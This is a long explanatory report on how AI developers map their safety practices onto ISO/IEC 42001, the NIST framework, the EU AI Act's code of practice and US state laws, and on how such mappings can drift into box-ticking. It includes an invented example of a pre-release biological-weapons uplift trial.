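# Mapping AI Safety Practices onto External Standards, and How Compliance Becomes Box-Ticking

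## What is being mapped, and onto what

In AI safety compliance, mapping means matching an AI developer's existing safety practices to requirements written by others. The result is normally a table, also called a crosswalk. Each row pairs an internal practice, such as testing before every release whether a model helps with biological weapons, with the passages of a law, code or standard that the practice should satisfy. Requirements that the practices don't meet, or meet only in part, go into a second list, called the gap analysis. Companies have done this for decades in quality management and information security. The main AI texts are newer. The oldest dates from January 2023, and several are not yet fully in force.

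A table that maps AI safety practices onto an external standard can be accurate in every row without making the models any safer. Critics call this box-ticking, but people use the term loosely. To define it in a way that evidence could confirm or refute, we first need to specify what each column contains.

### The developers' side

Most of the internal practices appear in frontier safety frameworks, in which developers publish their rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the model evaluation organisation METR, compares the twelve frameworks public in December 2025. The first framework dates from September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more have since made the same promise.

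In a typical framework, the company describes a threat model, meaning a plausible route from an AI model to severe harm, and uses it to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which existing protections would no longer be enough. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Staff then test the model for dangerous capabilities, and they have to try hard to draw these out because a half-hearted test will understate them. When a model reaches a threshold, the framework requires safeguards against misuse and tighter security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run without the safeguards. If the protections are not ready, the company must halt the model's release and, under some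 frameworks, its development.

Not every company has every part of this chain. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks and security for model weights in eleven, but capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to eliciting a model's full capabilities in seven. By METR's count, the three companies without thresholds are Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. The EU's code and California's statute both explicitly address thresholds, so a gap analysis for any of the three would show their absence as a gap.

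System cards and incident response records are also mapped onto external standards. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, giving test results and often the reasoning behind the decision to release it. Incident response covers what staff do when something goes wrong after release. METR's list of nine common elements doesn't list it separately, although EU law and the newer American statutes all require developers to report serious incidents.

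### Five terms and a restaurant kitchen

Suppose a food-safety standard contains the requirement "the kitchen shall monitor the temperature of chilled food and keep records". A control is what the restaurant does to meet that requirement, in this case keeping a thermometer in each fridge and having a cook read it twice a day and log the temperature. Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that the restaurant meets the requirement, and it can be as simple as the owner comparing the log with the standard and signing a declaration. If an outside firm inspects the kitchen and states in writing that it meets the standard, that is certification. Accreditation applies to the inspection firm. An accreditation body, usually a national one, examines the firm and recognises it as competent and impartial, without inspecting the kitchen itself.

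Management-system standards cover how an organisation sets policy, manages risk and corrects itself. The best-known certifiable standard for AI is of this type. For a restaurant, a certificate of this type would cover how the kitchen runs, but it would not be a laboratory test of tonight's soup.

### Four kinds of outside text

ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes it as the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system. It follows the same plan-do-check-act cycle as the older ISO standards for quality and information security. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine control objectives. Certification is voluntary, and accredited bodies perform it. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Auditors assess the organisation's processes, so a certified company may sell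 a model that no auditor has tested. The standard does not define which risks are unacceptable; that is left to context, contract or law.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance built around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ("Map" here means establishing the context of a risk, not matching practices to a standard.) In July 2024 it added a companion profile for generative AI, which covers twelve risk areas and suggests more than two hundred actions. NIST offers no certification for either document.

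Neither document is legally binding on its own, but a legislature can give either one legal effect. Colorado's original AI Act recognised both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as a basis for an affirmative defence, which may allow a defendant to avoid liability. Dhiman notes that Colorado repealed and replaced that statute in 2026. A company that had mapped its practices onto either text to support such a defence would have had to reassess how useful that work was.

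The third kind of text is a code tied to a law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its infrastructure. The category currently covers models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). The Act is vague on how providers should meet these duties. The European Commission released a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, and its safety and security chapter fills in the detail. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET 2025) highlights two documents the chapter requires: a framework setting out how the provider manages risk and which levels of risk it will accept, and a report for each model justifying the conclusion that its risks are acceptable.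 Developers who already published frameworks and system cards had a version of both, though CSET judged that the chapter went well beyond what the industry was doing. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support.

The fourth kind is statute, which in the United States has come from the states. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in final form in March 2026, also requires large developers to implement, publish and follow frameworks (Davis Polk, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) find the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires an annual independent audit. Illinois places its heaviest duties on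 developers with annual gross revenues above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

These statutes complicate the table because they require a large developer to "comply with" its own published framework. A developer that departs from its framework breaks the law, so a sentence that began as an internal practice also becomes a requirement. Because the developer writes that sentence, within the topics the statute lists, it can make compliance easier by keeping the promise vague.

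### Relying on a code and being presumed to conform

Under Article 55(2) of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers "may rely on codes of practice", such as the EU Code, to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Only European harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will take adherence to the standard as compliance with the Act, and only for the obligations that the standard covers. CSET's article overstates the Code's legal weight by saying that it offers a "presumption of conformity". Providers who follow neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission an adequate alternative.

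The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, ended any remaining doubt in July 2026. Its recital 41 states that the codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, the step that CSET had expected to give the Code its formal standing. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations and publishes its view of the code's adequacy.

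A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply on the points the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to make the case against it. A signatory of the Code still has to show that it complies. The Code gives it a recognised way to do so, but the Commission can still find its case inadequate. The two are easy to confuse. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission itself presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, although only the standards carry the presumption. As of October 2026, providers of general-purpose models could not get this presumption, because the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write a harmonised standard for those models.

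### The position in December 2026

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| EU, high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |

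In their first year, the EU's rules for general-purpose models imposed duties but no fines. That changed on 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities began to enforce the Act, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports. Since then, a frontier developer's mapping of its practices onto Article 55 has had legal consequences.

The rules for high-risk systems, by contrast, have been postponed. The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for AI in sensitive uses, which were due to apply on the same August day, by sixteen months. It delayed the rules for AI in products that already need safety approval, which were due in August 2027, by a year. The European Union said this was because standards and other guidance were late and national authorities were being set up slowly. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN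 and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

One standard, EN 18286:2026, has since been published. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which announced it in July, says it "changes everything". A published standard gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only after the European Commission has reviewed it against the Act and had it referenced in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Digital Policy Alert dates the reference for EN 18286 to 14 October 2026, so the presumption now exists for quality management of high-risk systems. That duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the other standards were still in development in October. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give the presumption, however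 much the two texts may overlap.

Who writes these standards has become a matter of complaint. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards organisations develop them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request concerns more than procedure because a technical committee's choice of wording can decide what a company must be able to show.

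### Why organisations map at all

The usual reason for mapping is to avoid duplicated work. Dhiman describes companies in which the security team pursues ISO/IEC 42001 as an extension of its existing information-security certificate, the engineers adopt the NIST framework, and the lawyers read the AI Act on their own. Each group then keeps its own inventory of AI systems, risk register and monitoring reports. Dhiman relies on documents and practitioners' accounts rather than original field data, but the description is plausible. A single library of controls, with a table showing which texts each control addresses, would let one test report serve several purposes.

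Customers also give companies a reason to map their practices onto external standards. According to Dhiman, the NIST framework is increasingly an expected baseline for American agencies and in procurement. ISO/IEC 42001 has become the usual way for a company to certify its AI governance. A supplier with a certificate and a crosswalk can use the same documents to answer many buyers.

Regulation also gives providers a reason to map their practices. A provider that stays outside the EU Code has to demonstrate another adequate means of compliance, which is hard to do without comparing its practices with each duty in Article 55 of the AI Act. Frontier models are also too expensive to build in regional versions. CSET thought it unlikely that a provider would train a separate model for each jurisdiction to avoid the Act, so a provider has to meet the requirements of the EU, California, New York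 and Illinois with one model and one set of practices.

Dhiman objects that many crosswalks imply that the texts they align are largely interchangeable, when differences in legal status "cannot be mapped away". A row that links an ISO control to an article of the AI Act may match the content correctly and still mislead a manager who thinks that meeting the control counts toward compliance with the Act.

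### A definition of box-ticking that can fail

Box-ticking means meeting the wording of a requirement without advancing its purpose. Anyone who dislikes a rule can say that it misses its purpose, so an accusation of box-ticking is closer to a complaint than a finding until it is tested. A reviewer can test it by writing down the result that a requirement exists to bring about, then asking whether that result would be worse if the organisation dropped the activity it uses to meet the requirement. If the result would be no worse, and an auditor would pass the activity, the organisation is ticking a box.

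In the kitchen example, the cook reads the thermometer twice a day and records nine degrees each time, which is too warm. Nobody moves the food or calls an engineer. The log is complete and accurate, so the restaurant has met the standard's requirement to monitor and record, but the food is as warm as it would be without the log. The same log would have served its purpose if someone had called an engineer after the first reading.

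The definition excludes some things that people often count as box-ticking. A cook who invents the figures has not met the wording of the requirement at all. Auditors call an unmet requirement a nonconformity, and this is one whether or not an auditor catches it. A developer that tested its models carefully before any law required it to is not ticking a box merely because the law left its conduct unchanged, since safety would suffer if the tests stopped. The extra form it now fills in about those tests might well be box-ticking. The risk also depends on how a requirement is worded. "Monitor and keep records" is much easier to satisfy emptily than "keep chilled food below five degrees", and management-system standards consist largely of requirements to monitor and record.

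For a frontier developer, the question is whether a dangerous-capability test can change a release decision. This is hard to observe because, when a model is well below the capability threshold, a thorough test and a perfunctory one lead to the same decision and similar paperwork. The informative cases are the few in which a test produced an unwelcome result. An assessor could create more of them by running the test on a model already known to have the capability, then checking whether the test detects it and whether anyone acts on the result. Workplace safety researchers can count injuries, but AI disasters are too rare for counting them to help.

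Scholars of organisations use a broader word, decoupling, for two lasting gaps. The first is between what an organisation formally adopts and what its staff do, and the second is between what the staff do and the result they intend. An observer can find the first gap by watching people work. The kitchen with the faithful log has the second gap. Watching the cook would reveal nothing wrong there, and only putting a thermometer in the food or asking what happened after the first nine would expose the problem.

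## How a mapping is made

Every row of a crosswalk contains a judgement about how two pieces of text relate, and competent people can judge the same pair differently. Most steps in making a mapping exist so that someone else can check those judgements. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) give the most detailed public method in NIST's *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy but expected it to work for any kind of information. They complain that many existing mappings record only that two items are related, so a reader can't tell whether the items are equivalent, one is a prerequisite for the other, or they merely overlap.

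### Fixing the scope

Before comparing anything, the mapper writes down who will use the mapping, why they need it, what kinds of items it relates, which direction it runs and how exhaustive it will be. A frontier developer might write, "Our compliance team needs to know which requirements of the EU Code's safety chapter our current practices already meet." A manager looking for practices that no outside text requires would need a mapping that runs the other way.

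A document may contain ten broad ideas, a hundred narrower ones and a thousand details. Scarfone and colleagues warn that including every weak relationship produces so many rows that the mapping loses its value, so they advise recording the strongest direct ones.

The scope also determines which requirements to leave out. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, mapped ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act's high-risk rules and the NIST AI framework onto one another for AI in road transport. They counted about 45 high-risk obligations in the Act and dropped eight that concern certifiers, market authorities and product marking, because engineers cannot carry those out, which left 37. They also dropped ten of NIST's 72 subcategories, which they considered background to the actual controls, leaving 62. They added 17 requirements from the body of the ISO standard to its 38 listed controls, making 55.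 The total was 154 items. Every percentage calculated later depends on that total, and another team could defend a different one.

### Splitting the requirements

One sentence in California's law contains four requirements: to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. If the mapper puts them all in a single row, a link to the published framework seems to satisfy the whole sentence. Giving each requirement its own row shows that the link is evidence only for "write" and "publish", and that someone still has to find records that staff followed the framework.

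For each item, Butt and colleagues record its number in the source, a one-sentence statement of the obligation, and the least evidence that would show someone had carried it out. The mapper can use the evidence column to check whether the source text has been split far enough, because two halves of a sentence that need different evidence belong in different rows.

*From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) notes that early manual methods of splitting took analysts a lot of time, and it proposes a way to automate the work. Its software first searches a whole regulation for clauses that contain requirements, whereas an earlier tool started from articles that somebody had already selected. A complete search matters because a clause the mapper misses never gets a row, and checking the existing rows will not reveal the omission.

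The mapper also needs the text of the standard itself, and ISO charges for its standards. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding tool, maps its controls to seventeen outside frameworks. It marks the ISO/IEC 27001 control numbers "unverified" because only secondary summaries were available, and tells readers to check them against their own copy of the standard.

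### Listing the practices

In the other column, each practice should have a description of what staff do, a named owner and a list of the records the work produces. *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) lists written policies, configuration files, authentication and audit logs, and notes of periodic reviews for controls on who can access an AI system. A practice that leaves no records may still be good, but the developer will struggle to show anyone that staff follow it.

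Ownership is harder to assign when several organisations are involved. Butt and colleagues distinguish between where evidence arises, who can change the system, and who has the legal duty. The same distinction applies when a developer hires an outside firm to test its models. The firm may hold the raw results while the developer is accountable for them, so the list should include both parties and how the results pass between them.

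### Four styles of mapping

Scarfone and colleagues describe four styles for stating how two items relate:

- A *concept crosswalk* records that two items are related and nothing more. It is quick to make and suits readers who only want to know where to look next.
- A *supportive relationship mapping* records how one item helps to achieve another. The supporting item may be one possible way of achieving it, a necessary part of it, or something that has to come before it. The mapper can also mark two items as identical, equivalent, contrary or unrelated.
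- A *set-theory mapping* records how much content two items share.
- A *structural mapping* records the hierarchy inside a document, such as which subcategories belong to which category. It is the most objective style, but it does not tell the reader whether achieving the category requires every subcategory.

Practices can relate to the requirement "restrict access to model weights" in different ways. Keeping a list of authorised staff is a necessary part of meeting it, storing the weights in tamper-resistant hardware is one of several ways to meet it, and finding all the copies has to come first. A concept crosswalk would link all three to the requirement without showing these differences.

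Anyone can turn a richer mapping into a concept crosswalk by deleting the details. Going the other way means judging every pair again.

### Five relations and three kinds of reason

The set-theory style is the most useful for finding gaps. It treats a practice and a requirement as two sets of content and compares how much they overlap. The kitchen standard from the previous section, "monitor the temperature of chilled food and keep records", illustrates all five possible results.

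| Practice compared with requirement | Example | Requirement met? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The cook reads the fridge thermometer and logs the temperature | Yes |
| Superset | The cook does both, and moves the food if the fridge is too warm | Yes |
| Subset | The cook reads the thermometer but writes nothing down | In part |
| Intersects | An alarm sounds when the fridge is too warm, but keeps no record | In part |
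| No relationship | The cook washes her hands | No |

The labels "subset" and "superset" swap if the mapper reverses the order of comparison or compares ways of complying instead of content. Butt and colleagues call one requirement stricter than another when the set of implementations that satisfy it is a proper subset of the set that satisfies the other. A requirement with more content usually leaves fewer ways to comply, so two teams could write opposite labels in the same cell and both be right. The table needs a note on which convention it follows.

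Each relation also needs a rationale, which in NIST's method can be *syntactic* (comparing the wording), *semantic* (comparing the meaning) or *functional* (comparing what happens when people carry out the two items). The choice of rationale can change the relation. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has an item on managing identities for "devices, users, and processes", and its Privacy Framework has an almost identical item for "individuals, processes, and devices". The two items intersect in wording but are equal in meaning, provided that "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people in both documents.

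A developer worried about box-ticking should insist on the functional rationale. A policy writer can copy a standard's vocabulary into a company policy in an afternoon, and every syntactic comparison will improve, even if the staff do nothing differently.

### Writing reasons and recording gaps

Scarfone and colleagues recommend that the mapper write a reason for every relation and start with a representative sample for other experts to review. The review reduces the effect of one person's bias and can reveal a poor choice of scope or style before anyone fills in hundreds of rows. They also suggest checking each pair in the opposite direction, which sometimes turns up relations the mapper missed.

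The mapper then needs a test for when partial coverage counts as a gap. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which maps network security rules onto industrial standards, uses a strict one. Each rule has a trigger and an action, and a requirement counts as a match only if it covers both. If it covers only one, the mapper notes the partial support and leaves the flag in place. The same test would work for incident reporting. Suppose a law requires developers to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days, and a developer has a good system for detecting incidents but no procedure for reporting them. The mapper would note the detection system in the row but leave the gap open until the developer adopts a reporting procedure.

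A useful gap entry lists the missing part, the person responsible for it and a date, or gives the reason for leaving the gap open.

### The statement of applicability

An organisation seeking certification to ISO/IEC 42001 must produce a statement of applicability, as it must for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard. The organisation assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs, and checks them against Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 to make sure it has not missed a necessary one. The statement lists the chosen controls and gives reasons for including them and for excluding any Annex A controls. An organisation may add its own controls, and it may leave out an Annex A control that neither its risk assessment nor any law or other outside requirement calls for.

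Two certified companies can therefore operate different sets of controls. A company that only uses other firms' models might justify leaving out controls on model development, which a frontier developer could hardly do. The certificate alone doesn't show which controls a company chose, so a customer should ask for the statement too. The customer can also compare the statement with the crosswalk. If a row in the crosswalk relies on a control that the statement excludes, one of the two documents is wrong.

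### Keeping the table current

A row can go out of date when either text changes, or when staff change the practice without telling compliance. The minimum protection is to record the version of each source and the date of each judgement. *Your ATs to Ts* (Hamer, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) does this in a mapping between cyberattack techniques and defensive tasks. It names the version of both catalogues and logs what changed between the first release in July 2025 and an update in August 2026. Dhiman keeps a machine-readable, version-controlled copy of a mapping of AI standards for the same reason.

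AI law has changed fast enough to make a mapping outdated within months. *UGAF-ITS* gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's high-risk duties and mentions the delay, then only a proposal, in a footnote. Butt and colleagues built their database so that a user can change individual obligations without rebuilding the rest, but they have not measured how much work an update takes.

### How 20 per cent becomes 75

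Suppose that a developer compares its incident-response practice with 40 requirements. The practice covers 8 of them whole and covers part of 14. It merely overlaps with another 8 and touches none of the remaining 10. The developer can now report two percentages:

- Mapped: (8 + 14 + 8) / 40 = 30 / 40 = 75%
- Fully met: 8 / 40 = 20%

The 75% and 20% figures are both correct. The gap analysis should have 32 entries, 22 of them partial gaps, yet a slide that reads "75% mapped" suggests the work is nearly done. If the developer had made only a concept crosswalk, it could not have calculated the 20%, because every link would look the same. Some scoring schemes give half a point for partial coverage, which here gives (8 + 11) / 40, or 47.5%. This scoring is accurate only if the partial matches are half complete on average, which nobody has checked.

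The mapped share also depends on how the mapper splits the requirements. If the mapper had merged the 10 unmapped requirements into 5 broader ones, the share would have risen to 30 out of 35, or 86%, without any change in what the developer does.

Published mappings show a similar spread. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a list of 247 AI controls. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports how the list compares with five other texts. Against the EU AI Act, 50 controls have no gap (20%), 112 have a partial gap (45%) and 85 have a full gap (34%), so 66% have at least a partial match. Against NIST's AI framework and its generative AI profile, 7% have no gap and 55% have at least a partial match.

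These figures show how much of the Alliance's matrix the other text covers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA CCM v4.0 Addendum* (2022), written for a Japanese government scheme, makes this direction explicit by identifying what the scheme lacks relative to the Alliance's older cloud matrix. The AI Act fully covers a fifth of the Alliance's AI controls, but a company that operates all 247 can't tell from these numbers how much of the Act it has met. Bregkou nevertheless cites the 59% "no gap" figure for ISO/IEC 42001 in recommending the matrix as a bridge to certification. That recommendation would need a figure for how much of the standard the matrix covers.

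Some vendors treat overlap as coverage. The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping* compares SOC 2, a set of criteria for auditing service companies, with the Alliance's cloud matrix, and reports 61 overlapping controls as "100% coverage". That percentage is based on SOC 2's 61 controls; based on the matrix's 197, it would be 31%. "Overlapping" could include partial matches, so neither percentage shows how many controls match in full.

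### Why mappings cannot be chained freely

A company that has mapped its practices to one standard, and finds a published table from that standard to a law, will be tempted to join the two. Whether it can do so depends on the relations. Consider three items:

- A, a company practice: encrypt the model weights and brief the board on security.
- B, a requirement in a standard: brief the board on security and train staff in the AI policy.
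- C, a requirement in a law: train staff in the AI policy and publish a summary of the training.

A overlaps B because both include the board briefing, and B overlaps C because both include the training, but A and C share nothing. A table that chained these overlaps would show the company partly meeting a legal requirement it has not begun to meet.

Containment and equality do carry over from one mapping to the next. If A lies wholly inside B, and B lies wholly inside C, then A lies inside C. But two items inside the same larger one may have nothing in common. "Encrypt the weights" and "train the staff" are both parts of "run a security programme", and doing one does nothing towards the other. Even containment and equality carry over reliably only if both tables use the same rationale. If one table matches items by wording and the next by function, A and C may not match in either sense. Scarfone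 and colleagues warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C, because each mapping has its own purpose and assumptions.

Hamer and colleagues used chaining to link 203 attack techniques to 73 tasks for securing software supply chains, since no direct mapping existed. They found 125 possible routes through other frameworks, but only 17 had the data needed to complete the chain. They then compared the chained links with links from three other methods: a language model, a mapping through an existing list of mitigations, and a manual reading of 106 reports on real attacks. Agreement among the four methods, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.1, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Together the methods proposed 4,458 different links, and the team kept the 251 that at least three methods supported.

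Their example chain runs from the theft of unsecured credentials, through two NIST documents, to the use of automated security scanning tools. Each step looks reasonable, but their final mapping does not link credential theft to the scanning tools.

### Shared control libraries

Mapping six texts directly onto each other takes 15 tables, one for each pair, and mapping n texts takes n(n − 1)/2. A control library reduces this to one table per text by mapping each text to a common list of controls. Every comparison between texts then depends on those controls, and a broad control can link requirements that have little to do with each other.

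Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They built the Unified Control Framework from a list of 50 ways AI can cause harm. They wrote at least one control for each, which gave them more than 100, then merged overlapping controls until 41 remained. To test the framework, they mapped it to Colorado's original AI Act, since repealed, and found controls for 13 of 14 requirements, although they count only 12 in their methods section. The framework had no control for the duty to disclose algorithmic discrimination, so they added a general incident-response control, bringing the total to 42.

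For the other checks, the team interviewed six colleagues about the list of harms and seven about the guidance for each control, and used Anthropic's model Claude to look for gaps and inconsistencies. Eisenberg et al. state that nobody has independently assessed whether a company using the framework would comply with the law.

They also acknowledge that keeping the list short meant combining very large undertakings into single controls. One of the 42, "Establish frontier AI safety framework", would cover all the thresholds, tests and security measures that METR compared across twelve companies. The framework leaves the detail to a "configuration", a list of specific tasks for each use and each law, so adopting the 42 controls without the configurations commits a company to very little. For example, New York City's law on automated hiring tools maps to a general control on fairness testing,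 and the configuration has to add the particular calculation that the law requires.

The AI Controls Matrix grew out of the Cloud Security Alliance's older cloud matrix, which it contains in full. One of its 18 domains has 13 controls on model security and covers threats such as the theft of weights. Volunteers and outside organisations have traditionally made the Alliance's mappings. Chin (2018), in *Methodology for the Mapping of the Cloud Controls Matrix*, admitted that the process had "evolved organically" without formal documentation, and announced a written method. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* invited the public to review a draft until July 2025, with its own authors deciding which comments to accept. Public review can catch errors, but it does not measure how often two experts would make the same judgement.

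That draft compared the matrix with ISO/IEC 42001 "complemented by" two information-security standards. If the 2026 figures rest on the same combination, they overstate how much of the matrix ISO/IEC 42001 covers on its own. The audit firm Schellman's first instruction for mapping the matrix to ISO/IEC 42001 is to download the Alliance's package, which includes the finished mapping. That gives a company two of the three columns it needs, but it still has to work out whether its own practices match the controls in the matrix.

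*UGAF-ITS* has the most explicit merging rules of the three libraries. Butt and colleagues reduced their 154 obligations to 12 controls by asking three questions about each pair. Do both require the same action on the same object, such as a dataset or a risk register? Would one document satisfy an assessor who asked about either? Would every way of meeting one also meet the other? Obligations that differ in object or action are not merged. If one document would not satisfy the assessor on both, the merged control needs two pieces of evidence.

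In their example, twelve obligations from the three texts concern datasets. Some require the organisation to check that the data are complete and representative, and others require it to look for unfair bias. Because these are different actions, the obligations go into two controls. Article 10 of the AI Act sets the objective for the data-quality control because it is more detailed than the ISO controls, and an organisation that meets it should also meet them. A clause that permits the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias has no counterpart in the other texts, so it remains separate.

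The checking is less impressive than the rules. Software followed every link among the obligations, controls and documents, and found none broken. But it checked only that each link led to an entry in its own database, and some of those entries cite parts of the standard that don't exist. Butt and colleagues write that ISO's Annex A has nine groups of controls, which are numbered A.2 to A.10 in the published standard, yet their catalogue cites twelve groups, with numbers up to A.18. They say that the software check cannot show whether experts would agree with the mappings. To test that, they plan to have two practitioners independently code 30 of the obligations, and will treat a kappa of 0.70 as success. Kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond chance, with a maximum of 1. They also found that a catalogue of eight controls would have produced the same structural results as their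 twelve controls, apart from a higher rate of consolidation, so the choice of twelve rests on their judgement about which activities to keep separate.

### Mapping with language models

Language models are an obvious tool for comparing thousands of pairs of short texts, and Hamer and colleagues measured how well they did it. Two researchers independently judged 150 pairs, each with an attack technique and a defensive task, and settled their disagreements. The team then gave the same pairs to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and chose OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which matched the researchers' answers on 82% of pairs at 3% of the cost of the other models.

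If the 82% match rate held across all 14,819 possible pairs between the two catalogues, about 2,700 answers would be wrong, more than ten times the 251 links that the team finally accepted. Raw agreement also overstates how well a mapper finds links when most pairs are unrelated. If four in five pairs are unrelated, a program that always answers "no" will be right 80% of the time.

The models in this test date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so the error rate has probably fallen, but the type of error may persist. When asked whether producing an attestation (a formal statement about how software was made) helps against attackers who disguise malicious files, the model answered yes. One can argue for that link, but the other methods didn't support it enough for it to enter the final mapping. Almost any two security measures are related somehow, so a mapper who asks only whether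 a relation exists will collect many weak ones.

People can agree well when they judge a list of candidates that has already been narrowed. For the 2026 update, two researchers examined 437 candidate links that the manual reading of attack reports and at least one other method had proposed, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.85. The update added only 79 links, so about four in five candidates failed despite support from at least two methods.

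In *Argument-Aware Semantic Alignment of Normative Texts*, Schroeder (2026) tested whether software maps requirements better when it uses the reasoning behind them as well as their wording. The test used expert-made links between the security rules for North America's electricity grid and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A language model split each requirement into parts, including its goal, the facts behind it, and the reason those facts call for the required action. Adding these parts improved the matching, and the reason was an especially strong signal. This fits the advice that human mappers write down their reasons, since two requirements can use mostly the same words but address different risks.

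The study also shows how hard it is to find good test data. The experts had recorded only matches, so Schroeder had to create the non-matches. Software chose 138 of the 198 non-matches because they had similar wording but no expert had linked them, and it paired the other 60 at random. If the experts had missed a real match, the test would count finding it as an error. The test set also contained equal numbers of matches and non-matches, while most pairs in a real crosswalk are unrelated, so false matches are a much bigger problem there.

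There are fewer published figures for AI standards. Butt and colleagues cite PASTA, a tool that uses language models to assess AI systems against five policies. Its ratings had a rank correlation of at least 0.626 with experts' judgements in a study with twelve participants. That task is closer to assessing compliance than to mapping, and even with that correlation, the tool and the experts could disagree about many individual requirements.

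*AspisAI* (2026) tries to limit the errors by splitting the work between a language model, which proposes links between standards, and a program with fixed rules, which accepts or rejects them. Because the model may propose different links each time, the system can repeat the process and measure how many accepted links stay the same. The program always gives the same result for the same proposal, which makes the process easier to audit. But the model can make the same mistake on every run, and the program will accept it each time if the rules don't exclude it.

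## A worked example: one pre-release test mapped to three sets of requirements

The company and numbers in this example are invented, but the procedure resembles those in published frontier safety frameworks. The company has annual revenue above $500 million and has just finished training a new model. It has promised in its framework that, before the release of every new model, staff will test whether the model can help with biological weapons.

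Staff recruit 40 people with undergraduate science degrees and ask them to plan a laboratory task that stands in for one step in making a weapon. Half can use the model and the internet, and the other half can use only the internet. Experts score each plan out of 100 without knowing which group it came from. The framework requires the company to add safeguards before release if the group with the model scores at least 15 points higher on average.

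The gain is 18 points. Engineers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. They make both safeguards cover the stand-in task so that a second trial can test them. In that trial, with 40 new participants, the gain falls to 3 points. The head of research signs a memo confirming that the company has met the conditions in its written release plan, and the model goes on sale.

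### What the three texts require

In ISO/IEC 42001, the trial belongs mainly under clause 6, on planning, and clause 8, on operation. The standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), covers the same three activities in both clauses: AI risk assessment (6.1.2 and 8.2), AI risk treatment (6.1.3 and 8.3) and AI system impact assessment (6.1.4 and 8.4). According to Schellman, the risk assessment requires the organisation to consider how likely each risk is and what it could do to the organisation, individuals and society, then compare the result with risk criteria. The organisation chooses those criteria, and the compliance vendor Speeki equates them with the organisation's own "risk appetite and tolerance".

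Control A.6.2.5 in Annex A covers deployment. According to Aviso Consultancy, the organisation should document a deployment plan and make sure "appropriate requirements" are met before deploying the system. Thamer James, another consultancy, adds that the organisation should define its release criteria and record the test results.

The EU Code's safety chapter is more specific. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divide it into ten commitments, each with its own measures. Six measures bear directly on the trial:

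- Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art.
- Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must justify why using them keeps the risk acceptable, and must leave a safety margin.
- Measure 4.2 allows the developer to proceed only if it has found the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
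- Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that withstand deliberate attack, such as jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.
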